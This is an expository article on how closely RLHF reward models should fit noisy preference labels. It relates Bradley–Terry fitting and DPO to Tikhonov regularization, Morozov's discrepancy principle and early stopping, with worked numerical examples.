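# How closely a reward model should fit noisy human preferences

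## What does a reward model fit, and how can it fit too closely?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, shows annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, and records which answer in each pair they prefer. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developer uses the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within post-training, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF is the main post-training tool for style and subtle preferences.

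Preference labels are noisy because annotators disagree with one another, and the same annotator asked twice may choose differently. A reward model that reproduces every label learns this noise along with the preferences, but one that barely responds to the labels learns too little about the preferences. How closely to fit the labels is therefore a choice, and mathematicians had already studied this kind of choice in the theory of inverse problems.

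### From choices to rewards, and from rewards to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The label records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or whether the annotator cared about the name or the caveat.

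To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives certainty, which causes most of the problems described below.

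*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each annotator sees the true reward of each answer plus a personal bias, and always picks the answer with the larger sum, so the randomness comes only from the biases. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution would give a different curve. The formula therefore assumes a particular distribution of noise, and it ties the size of the rewards to the size of that noise, since doubling the biases would have the same effect on the labels as halving the rewards.

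Training then adjusts the reward model to minimize the cross-entropy loss. For one label it is

−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

averaged over all labels. A reward model that gave the preferred answer a 50% chance incurs a loss of 0.69 on that label. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 10% it is 2.30. Minimizing this average is the same as maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the rewards under which the recorded labels were most probable.

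The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model regarded as a set of probabilities π(y|x) over answers. The training maximizes

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which this stage starts. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and the KL coefficient β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

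This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

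−ln σ(β ln[π/π_ref](preferred) − β ln[π/π_ref](rejected)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference labels in one step, and β ln(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward.

### Running the formula backwards

The Bradley–Terry formula converts rewards into choice probabilities, and the labels are random draws from those probabilities. Training has to infer the rewards from a finite set of labels. Inferring causes from their effects is called an inverse problem. Such a problem is ill-posed if its solution is not unique or if small errors in the data change the solution greatly, and both are true of preference learning.

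With unlimited labels, fitting them closely would do little harm. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus a weighted average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. The constant is the loss that the true probabilities would themselves incur, since individual choices can remain unpredictable even when their probabilities are known. Minimizing the expected loss therefore leads to the true probabilities, or to the nearest ones that the Bradley–Terry model allows if no set of rewards can produce them (for example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). With finite data, minimizing the loss leads toward the observed frequencies instead, and for a pair with one label that frequency is 0 or 1.

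The milder defect is that the rewards are not unique. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so no number of labels could reveal the change. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy does not change either, because the extra factor e^(5/β) appears in every numerator and in Z(x), and so cancels. A convention removes the ambiguity. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, require the rewards to average zero over a fixed distribution of prompts and answers. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to compared attempts at a task, re-centres the scores after each step of the fit.

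A more serious version arises when no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, because each group's scores can then be shifted by a different constant without changing the fit. Preference data for language models consist almost entirely of such unlinked groups. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this with a public arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model can work with much thinner data only because it computes the reward from features of the text, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers.

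### Three wins out of three

Instability is a more serious problem. Suppose that annotators compare answer A with answer B three times and choose A every time. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The total loss is 3 ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.38 at d = 2 and 0.02 at d = 5. It keeps falling as d grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of d is infinite.

If an annotator mislabels one comparison, so that A wins two and loses one, the loss is smallest where σ(d) = 2/3. The best-fitting d then falls from infinity to ln 2, or about 0.69.

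Labels can all favour the same option even when the preference is moderate. If the true chance of choosing A is 80%, the true difference in reward is ln 4, about 1.39, but three labels all favour A with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the estimated difference is then infinite. With a single label per pair, the estimate is always infinite and sometimes in the wrong direction. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the fit then puts it infinitely far above the third. If it loses, which has probability 0.27, the fit puts it infinitely far below, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0.

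The general condition for a finite estimate goes back to Lester Ford in 1957. It can be stated using arrows, drawn from one item to another whenever the first has beaten the second at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the result that, once a constraint has removed the free constant, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. Two answers with a 3–0 record do not meet this condition, and neither does any pair with a single label.

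A neural network shares features across pairs instead of estimating each pair separately, but this does not solve the problem when the network is large. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Liu and colleagues note, the fit becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied that regression with at least as many parameters as labels. Some setting of the weights then fits every label, including the wrong ones, and gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights without limit. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the expected loss on new data grows without bound. In a simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 labels, the excess error on new data was small when training stopped at a suitable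 point and grew once the model fitted all its training labels. The theorems assume Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model, so they describe the mechanism rather than any particular reward model.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, and this is enough for picking the best of several candidates. But the standard policy objective also uses the size of the reward differences, through the factor e^(r/β). Fitting the labels too closely can also harm the ranking itself. Wu and colleagues find that, for a broad class of problems, any estimator that fits every training label needs exponentially many labels to come close to the best possible error rate in predicting choices, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many.

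*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the fitted difference is infinite, the best policy gives the losing answer probability zero, however strong the KL penalty is. DPO is especially prone to this because it has no separate reward model whose training could stop while the difference is still finite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO on pairs that share no answers, with one free parameter per answer. For every positive β, the loss approaches its lowest value only as the probability of the rejected answers goes to zero relative to that of the preferred ones. The loss doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, so the minimizers include policies that put nearly all of it on answers that appear nowhere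 in the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change the limit. One parameter per answer is a drastic simplification, but Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one or a few labels.

### Where a developer can hold back the fit

Regularization means pulling a solution toward a prior guess, such as "these two answers are about equally good", instead of relying on the data alone. The most direct form adds a penalty on large rewards to the loss. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses a squared penalty to keep reward values bounded, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* adds one to its Bradley–Terry fit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gets a finite optimum from a KL term in the reward model's own loss, which is different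 from the KL penalty on the policy.

The three-label example shows what a penalty buys. Add (α/2)d² to the total loss, where α is the regularization parameter, and minimize again:

| α | Reward difference after 3–0 | Implied chance of choosing A | Reward difference after 2–1 | Implied chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 4.24 | 99% | 0.68 | 66% |
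| 0.1 | 2.43 | 92% | 0.60 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.29 | 57% |

Any positive α makes the estimate finite. A larger α makes it less sensitive to a single flipped label, but also biases it more toward "no preference". If the true difference is 1.39 and all the labels agree, the estimate is too high with α = 0.1 and too low with α = 1. An α near 0.43 would give the correct estimate, but finding that value requires already knowing the true difference.

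Altering the data has a similar effect. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the win–loss record so that a unique finite estimate always exists. For instance, adding half a win to each side changes a 3–0 record to 3.5–0.5 and the estimated difference from infinity to ln 7, about 1.95. Adding a tenth of a win instead gives 3.43, so the size of the alteration acts as a regularization parameter.

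Most developers stop training early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train a reward model for a single pass over the labels, to avoid overfitting. The model starts by scoring responses almost equally, and the gaps between scores grow as it trains, so the number of steps plays roughly the same role as 1/α. Wu and colleagues show that, for smooth convex losses, early stopping and a squared penalty give similar but not identical solutions. When they match each stopping time with a suitable penalty, the two solutions differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that limiting the reward model's fit in this way, more than the KL penalty, is why RLHF with a separate reward model often holds up better than DPO.

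The KL penalty applies after the developer has fitted the reward, so no value of β will repair that fit. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two failures. In reward overfitting, the reward model's loss on fresh labels starts to rise, which researchers have seen after a single pass over the data. This failure depends on how closely the model fits the labels, which α or the stopping time controls. In overoptimization, the policy's true quality first improves and then declines as training on the learned reward moves it away from the reference policy. β controls how far it moves. The distinction is less clear in DPO because its only loss includes β, but early stopping or an added penalty still limits the fit. Morozov's discrepancy rule, which picks the strongest regularization that keeps the mismatch with the data no larger than about the noise, is a rule for choosing α.

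## How does the discrepancy rule work when the noise level is known?

Morozov published his rule in 1966 for a simpler setting than preference learning, in which a known linear map turns the unknown quantity into data and the measurement error has a known maximum size. Preference labels fit that description badly, because the logistic function is not linear and the developer doesn't know a bound on the error. But mathematicians understand the rule best in the linear case, where a reader can check small examples by hand.

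### Dividing by small numbers

Let f be the unknown, A the linear map, and g = Af the data that f would produce without noise. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) give several examples in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*. In X-ray tomography, f is the density inside a body and g is how much each beam weakens passing through it. In a badly focused photograph, f is the sharp image and g is the blurred one. In heat flow along a metal rod, f is the starting temperature along the rod and g is the temperature some time later. Heat flow smooths out fine detail, so recovering f means restoring detail that has almost vanished.

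For a large class of linear maps A, f splits into perpendicular patterns, and A scales each one by its own factor sₙ, the singular value, which measures how much of the pattern remains in the data. The nth component of the data is then gₙ = sₙfₙ, so inverting the map means dividing by sₙ. This also turns any noise eₙ in that component into eₙ/sₙ.

In a rod of length 1 with its ends held at zero and heat flowing at unit rate, the temperature pattern with one hump shrinks to 37% of its original height after 0.1 units of time. The pattern with two humps shrinks to 1.9%, and the pattern with three to 0.014%. Running the process backwards multiplies the noise in those patterns by about 2.7, 52 and 7,200. Clason (2020, revised 2026) warns in the lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* that when singular values (here, the shrinkage factors) fall exponentially or faster, one can generally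 expect no more than a very rough approximation. Differentiating a noisy curve amplifies noise less, because the factor for the nth pattern grows only in proportion to n, though it is above 300 by the hundredth pattern.

If there are infinitely many patterns, the singular values of such a map tend to zero, so the amplification has no upper limit. If there are finitely many, the amplification is at most 1 divided by the smallest singular value, which may still be far too large in practice.

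A two-component example shows most of what follows. Let A multiply the first component by 1 and the second by 0.1, and let the truth be f = (1, 1), so the exact data are (1, 0.1). The noise level δ is 0.05, so the noise vector has length at most 0.05. Suppose all of that 0.05 falls on the second reading. Plain inversion then gives 1.5 for the second component if the noise raises the reading to 0.15, and 0.5 if it lowers the reading to 0.05. The same noise on the first reading would have caused an error of only 0.05.

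### Tikhonov's compromise

Andrei Tikhonov proposed the standard remedy in 1963. Instead of solving Af = g for the noisy data, which we can write as g^δ, one minimizes

½‖Af − g^δ‖² + (α/2)‖f‖²,

where the double bars denote length. The penalty is the same one that earlier kept the reward difference finite after three wins out of three, but the mismatch is now a squared distance instead of a cross-entropy loss. Here the answer has a closed form. In each component it is

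fₙ = sₙgₙ^δ / (sₙ² + α).

When sₙ² is much larger than α, this is almost plain division. When sₙ² is much smaller than α, the result is close to zero, the prior guess. Any other prior guess f̄ works equally well if the penalty is ‖f − f̄‖².

Substituting gₙ^δ = sₙfₙ + eₙ splits the error of the nth component into two parts:

−[α/(sₙ² + α)] × fₙ + [sₙ/(sₙ² + α)] × eₙ.

The first part is bias, which grows with α and would be present even with perfect data. The second is amplified noise. Its multiplier never exceeds 1/(2√α), however small sₙ is, so a larger α lowers the limit on amplification. In the two-component example with α = 0.005, the bias in the second component is −1/3, and noise of ±0.05 adds ±1/3. The estimate is 1 if the two errors cancel and 1/3 if they add up.

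Clason sorts the rules for choosing α by the information they use. An a priori rule computes α from δ alone, without using the data. With such a rule, Tikhonov's solution converges to the truth as δ goes to zero if α also goes to zero, but α must shrink more slowly than δ². Setting α = δ meets this condition. The best formula depends on properties of the truth that are rarely known, and an a priori rule can't adjust α to the data. With α = δ = 0.05, the estimated second component is 0.25 for the data (1, 0.15) and 0.08 for (1, 0.05), both far too small.

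An a posteriori rule uses both the noise level δ and the data, and the best known is Morozov's discrepancy principle. Heuristic rules use only the data, so they can be used when δ is unknown, but in infinite-dimensional ill-posed problems they cannot guarantee convergence for every possible noise.

### Morozov's rule

The rule needs the data, the noise level δ and a safety factor τ slightly greater than 1. It has two cases.

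If the prior guess f̄ already fits the data to within τδ (‖Af̄ − g^δ‖ ≤ τδ), the rule leaves it unchanged, which corresponds to α = ∞.

Otherwise, take the largest α whose solution f_α satisfies ‖Af_α − g^δ‖ ≤ τδ.

Clason states the rule with a prior guess of zero and writes that when the data are indistinguishable from noise, "the best reconstruction is no reconstruction". Klinkhammer and Plato (2022), in *Analysis of the discrepancy principle for Tikhonov regularization*, allow any prior guess. The residual never falls as α grows, so one can start with a large α, shrink it by a constant factor each time, and stop at the first value whose residual is at most τδ. For nonlinear maps the residual may jump past τδ as α changes, so there may be no α whose residual is exactly τδ. Klinkhammer and Plato therefore accept an α if its residual is at most τδ and some slightly larger α, within a fixed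 multiple, has a residual of at least τδ. Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Conditional Moment Models via the Discrepancy Principle*, state the linear version with the same two conditions.

The search can fail if the data contain something that A could never produce. The residual then can't fall below a certain value, and if that value is above τδ, no α is small enough. Clason excludes this case by assuming that the outputs of A come arbitrarily close to any possible data. In an application, if the residual stays above τδ however small α is, the model may be wrong or δ may be too low.

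### Why not fit more closely?

The rule stops at δ to avoid fitting the noise. If the noise has length exactly δ, the true solution f also leaves a residual of δ, because Af − g^δ is the noise with its sign reversed. A solution with a smaller residual matches the observations better than the true solution does, which is possible only if it reproduces some of the noise.

More generally, every f whose predicted data lie within δ of the observations could have produced them. With the data (1, 0.15) and the first component set to 1, the second component could be anything from 1 to 2. With the data (1, 0.05), it could be anything from 0 to 1. The data don't favour any candidate over another, because the noise bound limits only the noise vector's length, not its direction. Plain inversion picks the middle of the range, 1.5 or 0.5, only because that value makes the residual zero.

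Morozov's rule selects a Tikhonov solution, which is the closest to the prior guess of all the candidates that fit the data to within τδ. When the prior guess is zero, this is the shortest candidate. The truth is always among the candidates, so the selected solution is never longer than the truth. Its error is therefore at most twice the truth's length, however small the singular values are, a guarantee that plain inversion lacks.

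It also shows that the rule will miss the truth by a wide margin if the truth lies at the far end of the candidates, away from the prior guess.

### The same truth, measured twice

Both things happen in the two-component example. To keep the numbers clean, set τ = 1.

With the data (1, 0.15), the residual reaches 0.05 at α of about 0.005. The solution is then (0.995, 1.002), almost exactly the truth, whereas plain inversion gives (1, 1.5). This accuracy is partly luck, because the noise pushed the second reading up by δ, away from the prior guess, and the rule pulled it back by nearly the same amount.

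With the data (1, 0.05), the noise has pushed the second reading toward zero, and the rule pulls it further. The second reading is so small that ignoring it would leave a residual of only 0.05, so the search stops at a much larger α, about 0.033. The solution is (0.97, 0.12), which is clearly worse than the (1, 0.5) from plain inversion.

Nor is the rule's advantage in the first draw evidence that it protects against the worst case here. No noise of length 0.05 can give plain inversion an error above 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the rule's error in the second draw is 0.88. The protection appears only when the singular value is smaller. If the second singular value is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the exact data are (1, 0.01), and the same noise gives a second reading of 0.06 or −0.04:

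| Second singular value | Data | α | Second component, Morozov's rule | Distance from the truth, Morozov's rule | Distance from the truth, plain inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0.15) | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.05) | 0.033 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.06) | 0.0005 | 1.00 | less than 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.01 | (1, −0.04) | 0.031 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 5 |

In the last row, the rule leaves the second component near the prior guess, with an error of about 1, while plain inversion returns −4. Which method does better depends on how δ/s, the noise level divided by the singular value, compares with the distance from the prior guess to the truth. When δ/s is much larger, staying near the guess is safer. When δ/s is smaller, as in the first two rows, the data are informative enough to use, and staying near the guess can throw information away.

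A safety factor τ above 1 makes the fit even more cautious. With τ = 1.1, the second component falls from 1.00 to 0.95 in the first draw and from 0.12 to 0.10 in the second.

### Bounding the solution instead

Valentin Ivanov's quasi-solution method sets a bound R on the length of f, rather than a target for the residual, and picks the best-fitting f within that bound. Becker (2018) notes in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* that this method converges without knowledge of δ, but it needs an upper bound on the solution's size instead.

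For a linear problem, Ivanov's solution is also a Tikhonov solution for some α, or plain inversion if the bound has no effect. Here α depends on a bound on the solution's length instead of the noise level. Suppose we know that the true solution in the first two rows of the table has length R = √2. With the data (1, 0.15), plain inversion gives a longer solution, and shortening it to √2 gives a second component of 1.00. With the data (1, 0.05), plain inversion gives (1, 0.5), which Ivanov's method leaves unchanged because its length, 1.12, is within the bound. Ivanov's method matches Morozov's rule on the first draw and does better on the second.

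That success depends on choosing R well. A bound of 2 leaves the first draw uncorrected at (1, 1.5), while a bound of 1 shrinks its second component to 0.28. An engineer who has calibrated an instrument may know δ but have little idea of R. The reverse may be true for someone estimating a quantity with physical limits.

### Small errors in the data, large errors in the solution

A large change in f can cause only a small change in Af, so an estimate can predict the data well and still be far from f. Tan and Syrgkanis distinguish two errors. The weak error is ‖A(f_α − f)‖, the distance between the data the estimate predicts and the noiseless data the truth would produce. The strong error is ‖f_α − f‖, the distance between the estimate and the truth.

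Morozov's rule limits the weak error directly. The estimate's predictions lie within τδ of the observations, and the observations lie within δ of the exact data, so the weak error is at most (τ + 1)δ. In the second draw, with singular values 1 and 0.1, the weak error is 0.094, just under the limit of 0.1, but the strong error is 0.88. In the last row of the table, where the second singular value is 0.01, the estimate predicts the exact data better, with a weak error of only 0.03, but is further from the truth, with a strong error of 1.01.

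In an infinite-dimensional problem, no constant multiple of the weak error is guaranteed to bound the strong error. An error in a single pattern with a tiny singular value can make the strong error very large while barely changing the predictions. Bounding the strong error using the weak error therefore requires an assumption about the truth.

### What happens as the noise shrinks

The strong error converges without any quantitative assumption of that kind. Clason proves that, for Tikhonov's method with Morozov's rule and any τ > 1, it goes to zero as δ does. This holds even if, at each δ, an adversary chooses the most damaging noise of length up to δ. If several solutions produce the same data, the estimates converge to the one nearest the prior guess. The theorem takes A and δ as known and treats the noise as a bounded error rather than as a random draw.

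The proof has to bound both the bias and the amplified noise. The residual condition bounds the bias, because a solution that fits the noisy data within τδ must also be close to the exact data. Bounding the amplified noise requires showing that α is not too small, and this step depends on the safety factor τ. Because α is the largest acceptable value, the residual at 2α is above τδ. Noise accounts for at most δ of that residual, so bias must account for more than (τ − 1)δ. An α large enough to cause that much bias is also large enough to limit the amplification. If τ were 1, this lower bound on the bias would be zero, and the argument would give no lower limit on α.

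The case in which the rule returns the prior guess (α = ∞) also matters for the proof. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the classical linear theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also required an example that satisfied the assumptions of each theorem. For one theorem, which comes from a standard 1996 textbook and derives convergence from good error rates, the only example the agents could find at first was the map that sends everything to zero. The theorem assumes that a method returns exactly zero whenever the norm of the data is at most δ. Morozov's rule does this if it includes the α = ∞ case, but Tikhonov's method with a finite α does not, and neither does any a priori rule that converges. The textbook applied the theorem only to Morozov's rule with the α = ∞ case included,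 which is sound, but it also stated that every rule it considered met the assumption. An earlier version of Clason's lecture notes used the theorem where it does not apply, for a priori rules and for Morozov's rule without the α = ∞ case. The convergence results still hold, with machine-checked proofs that avoid the faulty step.

Convergence doesn't determine how fast the error shrinks. Clason shows that for an ill-posed problem, no method has an error bound that depends only on δ and holds for every true solution whose data have bounded length. However small δ is, some true solution has a large enough component in patterns with tiny singular values to make the method's error exceed any such bound.

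### Source conditions

A source condition rules such truths out. It requires the component of the truth in each pattern to have the form

fₙ = sₙ^ν × wₙ,

where the numbers wₙ together form a vector of length at most ρ. Since sₙ^ν is small when sₙ is small, the truth can have little of itself in the patterns that A nearly erases. The exponent ν sets how strict the requirement is, and ρ sets its scale. For differentiation, the condition with ν = 2 means roughly that the unknown derivative is itself smooth, with a second derivative whose size is at most ρ.

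This assumption fixes the best possible rate, and a short argument shows why. Suppose that the truth consists of a single pattern, with fₙ = ρsₙ^ν. Its exact data have length ρsₙ^(ν+1). If that equals δ, noise can cancel the data completely, and the observer sees zero. But zero is also what the observer would see if the truth were zero. A method that answers zero, as Morozov's rule does, makes an error equal to the truth's whole length. Writing that length in terms of δ gives

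δ^(ν/(ν+1)) × ρ^(1/(ν+1)).

No method can achieve a worst-case error of smaller order than this. With ν = 1, the error shrinks like the square root of δ, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the error tenfold. A larger ν brings the exponent of δ closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

In a problem with finitely many components and no zero singular values, every truth satisfies a source condition for every ν, so only ρ is informative. For the truth (1, 1) with singular values 1 and 0.1, the condition with ν = 1 needs w = (1, 10), so ρ is about 10 and the formula gives 0.71. The rule's error in the bad draw, 0.88, is of the same order. If the second singular value is 0.01, ρ rises to about 100 and the formula gives 2.2, which is more than the length of the truth, so the source condition adds nothing to the advice to stay near the prior guess.

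An a priori rule needs ν and ρ to reach the best rate, because the right α is proportional to (δ/ρ)^(2/(ν+1)). Morozov's rule chooses α from the residual without using ν or ρ, and for ν up to 1 it achieves the best rate up to a constant factor. This is its main advantage over formulas based on δ alone. Klinkhammer and Plato extend the theory to much rougher true solutions, which satisfy only a logarithmic version of the source condition and for which the penalty is infinite. Convergence is correspondingly slow in these cases.

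### Saturation

Tikhonov's method stops benefiting from smoothness in the truth beyond ν = 2, a limit called saturation. The bias in each component is α/(sₙ² + α) times that component of the truth, so for small α it shrinks in proportion to α and no faster, however smooth the truth is. The amplified noise is of order δ/√α. The two balance when α is of order δ^(2/3), which gives an error of order δ^(2/3), the best rate for ν = 2. Clason proves that no a priori rule can improve on this rate with Tikhonov's method unless the truth is zero, so the rate is no better for ν = 5 than for ν = 2.

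Under Morozov's rule, saturation sets in earlier, at ν = 1. The bias affects the rule only through the residual, after A has acted on it. For a very smooth truth, its contribution to the residual is also proportional to α, so the residual reaches the threshold when α is of order δ. This is smaller than the ideal δ^(2/3), so the rule regularizes too weakly, and the amplified noise, of order δ/√δ = √δ, dominates the error. If δ is one millionth, the error is about one thousandth under Morozov's rule and one ten-thousandth under the best a priori choice of α, ignoring constants.

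The loss matters only when the noise is small and the truth is smooth. Ways to avoid it include measuring the residual with a different norm and repeating Tikhonov's method, using each solution as the prior guess for the next round. Tan and Syrgkanis show that, in their statistical setting, t rounds with a discrepancy rule match the rates achievable when ν is known, as long as ν is at most 2t − 1.

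Early stopping avoids saturation. Landweber's method starts from zero and takes gradient steps on the squared residual, with no penalty, and the number of steps again corresponds to 1/α. Morozov's rule is then to stop at the first step whose residual is at most τδ. This needs no extra computation, because each step already computes the residual. Clason shows that this rule achieves the best rate, up to a constant factor, for every positive ν. As long as the residual exceeds 2δ, each further step brings the estimate closer to the truth. After that, the residual keeps falling but the error may start to rise.

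The stopping time can vary widely from one draw of the data to the next. In the two-component example with singular values 1 and 0.1, a step size of 0.5 and τ = 1, the rule stops after 220 steps when the data are (1, 0.15), and the second component of the estimate is 1.00. When the data are (1, 0.05), the rule stops after 7 steps, and the second component of the estimate is 0.02.

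## Does the rule survive random noise and learned models?

The classical guarantee for Morozov's rule requires noise of a known maximum size δ. Suppose instead that we observe an unknown function f at n inputs, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance v. (From here on, n counts observations and j numbers the patterns.) If the errors are Gaussian, no finite δ bounds them. We could pick a δ that the noise rarely exceeds, but the guarantee would be loose. It limits the weak error, the error in the predictions, to (τ + 1)δ, and δ per observation stays at about √v however many observations we collect. More data should improve the fit, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. The classical proof can't use this cancellation, because it must also cover the worst case, in which all the noise lines up with a single pattern.

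A safety factor fixed above 1 causes a similar problem. With τ = 1.1, the rule may stop once the average squared residual falls to 1.21v. Up to about 0.21v of that can be real signal that the fit has missed, whatever the value of n.

### Why the noise level is still the right target on average

Compared with plain inversion, Tikhonov's method shrinks the jth component by the factor sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + α). The sum of these factors is the effective dimension,

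N(α) = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + α),

which measures how many free coefficients the fit is in effect using. With singular values 1 and 0.1 and α = 0.005, it is 0.995 + 0.667, or about 1.66. Plain inversion would use both coefficients fully and have an effective dimension of 2.

Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, use this quantity to explain where the rule stops. They study kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input from the observations at similar inputs. The kernel is the measure of similarity, and choosing it fixes the patterns and their singular values. The expected average squared residual is then

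bias² + v − m × v/n,

where bias² is the average squared signal that the fit misses and m lies between N(α) and 2N(α). With strong regularization the missed signal keeps the residual above v. With weak regularization the fit absorbs noise, and the residual drops below v. The two effects cancel when bias² is between one and two times vN(α)/n. But vN(α)/n is also an upper bound on the error that absorbed noise causes. So a residual of v marks the point where bias and absorbed noise are in rough balance, and Celisse and Wahl show that the expected error there is at most three times the smallest possible value of bias² + vN(α)/n.

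### The 1/√n limit

These results hold for the expected residual, but in practice we see only one draw. Even the true f leaves a residual equal to the average of the eᵢ², which for Gaussian noise has mean v and standard deviation v√(2/n). Nguyen and Mücke (2026) prove in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* that this average differs from v by at least v/√n with probability at least 1/60. That bound is very loose, since with many observations the normal approximation gives a probability near 48%.

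With 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of the average squared noise is 4.5% of v. That is fifteen times the expected squared prediction error of a least-squares fit with three coefficients, which is 3v/n, or 0.003v. Suppose the method is spectral cut-off, which fits the first few patterns completely and ignores the rest. Each extra pattern of pure noise it fits lowers the average squared residual by about v/n, so if the average squared noise is one standard deviation larger than expected, the method must fit about 45 such patterns before the residual falls to v. If the noise is one standard deviation smaller, the rule can stop with 0.045v of signal still missing.

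Gilles Blanchard, Marc Hoffmann and Markus Reiß studied a simplified setting in which each component has its own independent Gaussian error. They proved that for spectral cut-off, no stopping rule based on the raw residual avoids this loss. They also proved that early stopping comes close to the best stopping time whenever the best achievable error is large enough to hide the fluctuation. Celisse and Wahl extended this positive result to kernel regression with gradient descent, Tikhonov's method and similar procedures. They showed that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times the best achievable error plus a term of order v/√n.

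Whether the extra term matters depends on how smooth f is. With no assumption about how fast the singular values shrink, the standard rate for the squared prediction error is n^(−(ν+1)/(ν+2)), where ν is the exponent in the source condition. At ν = 0, which requires only that the unknown have finite length, this rate is 1/√n. For rougher functions the best rate is slower than 1/√n, and the raw rule achieves it. For all smoother functions the raw rule's guarantee stays at 1/√n, and Celisse and Wahl call the rule "useless when estimating smooth functions". With 10,000 observations and ν = 1, ignoring constants, the raw rule guarantees a squared error of 0.01, while about 0.002 is possible.

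### Watching only part of the residual

Most of the fluctuation comes from patterns that the fit will never use. With 1,000 observations and an effective dimension of 20, about 980 dimensions of the residual contain almost nothing but noise, and they drown out the few that show whether the fit has missed something. Blanchard and Peter Mathé proposed in 2012 to give those dimensions less weight. In Celisse and Wahl's version for kernels, the rule stops at the first step where

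Σⱼ wⱼ × (residual in pattern j)² ≤ v × N(α₀)/n, with wⱼ = sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + α₀).

The right-hand side is the average amount that pure noise would contribute to the left-hand side. α₀ sets how many patterns count, and the procedure also stops if its regularization weakens to α₀. The fluctuation is now of order v√N(α₀)/n instead of v/√n. For n = 1,000 and N(α₀) = 20, it falls from about 0.032v to 0.0045v.

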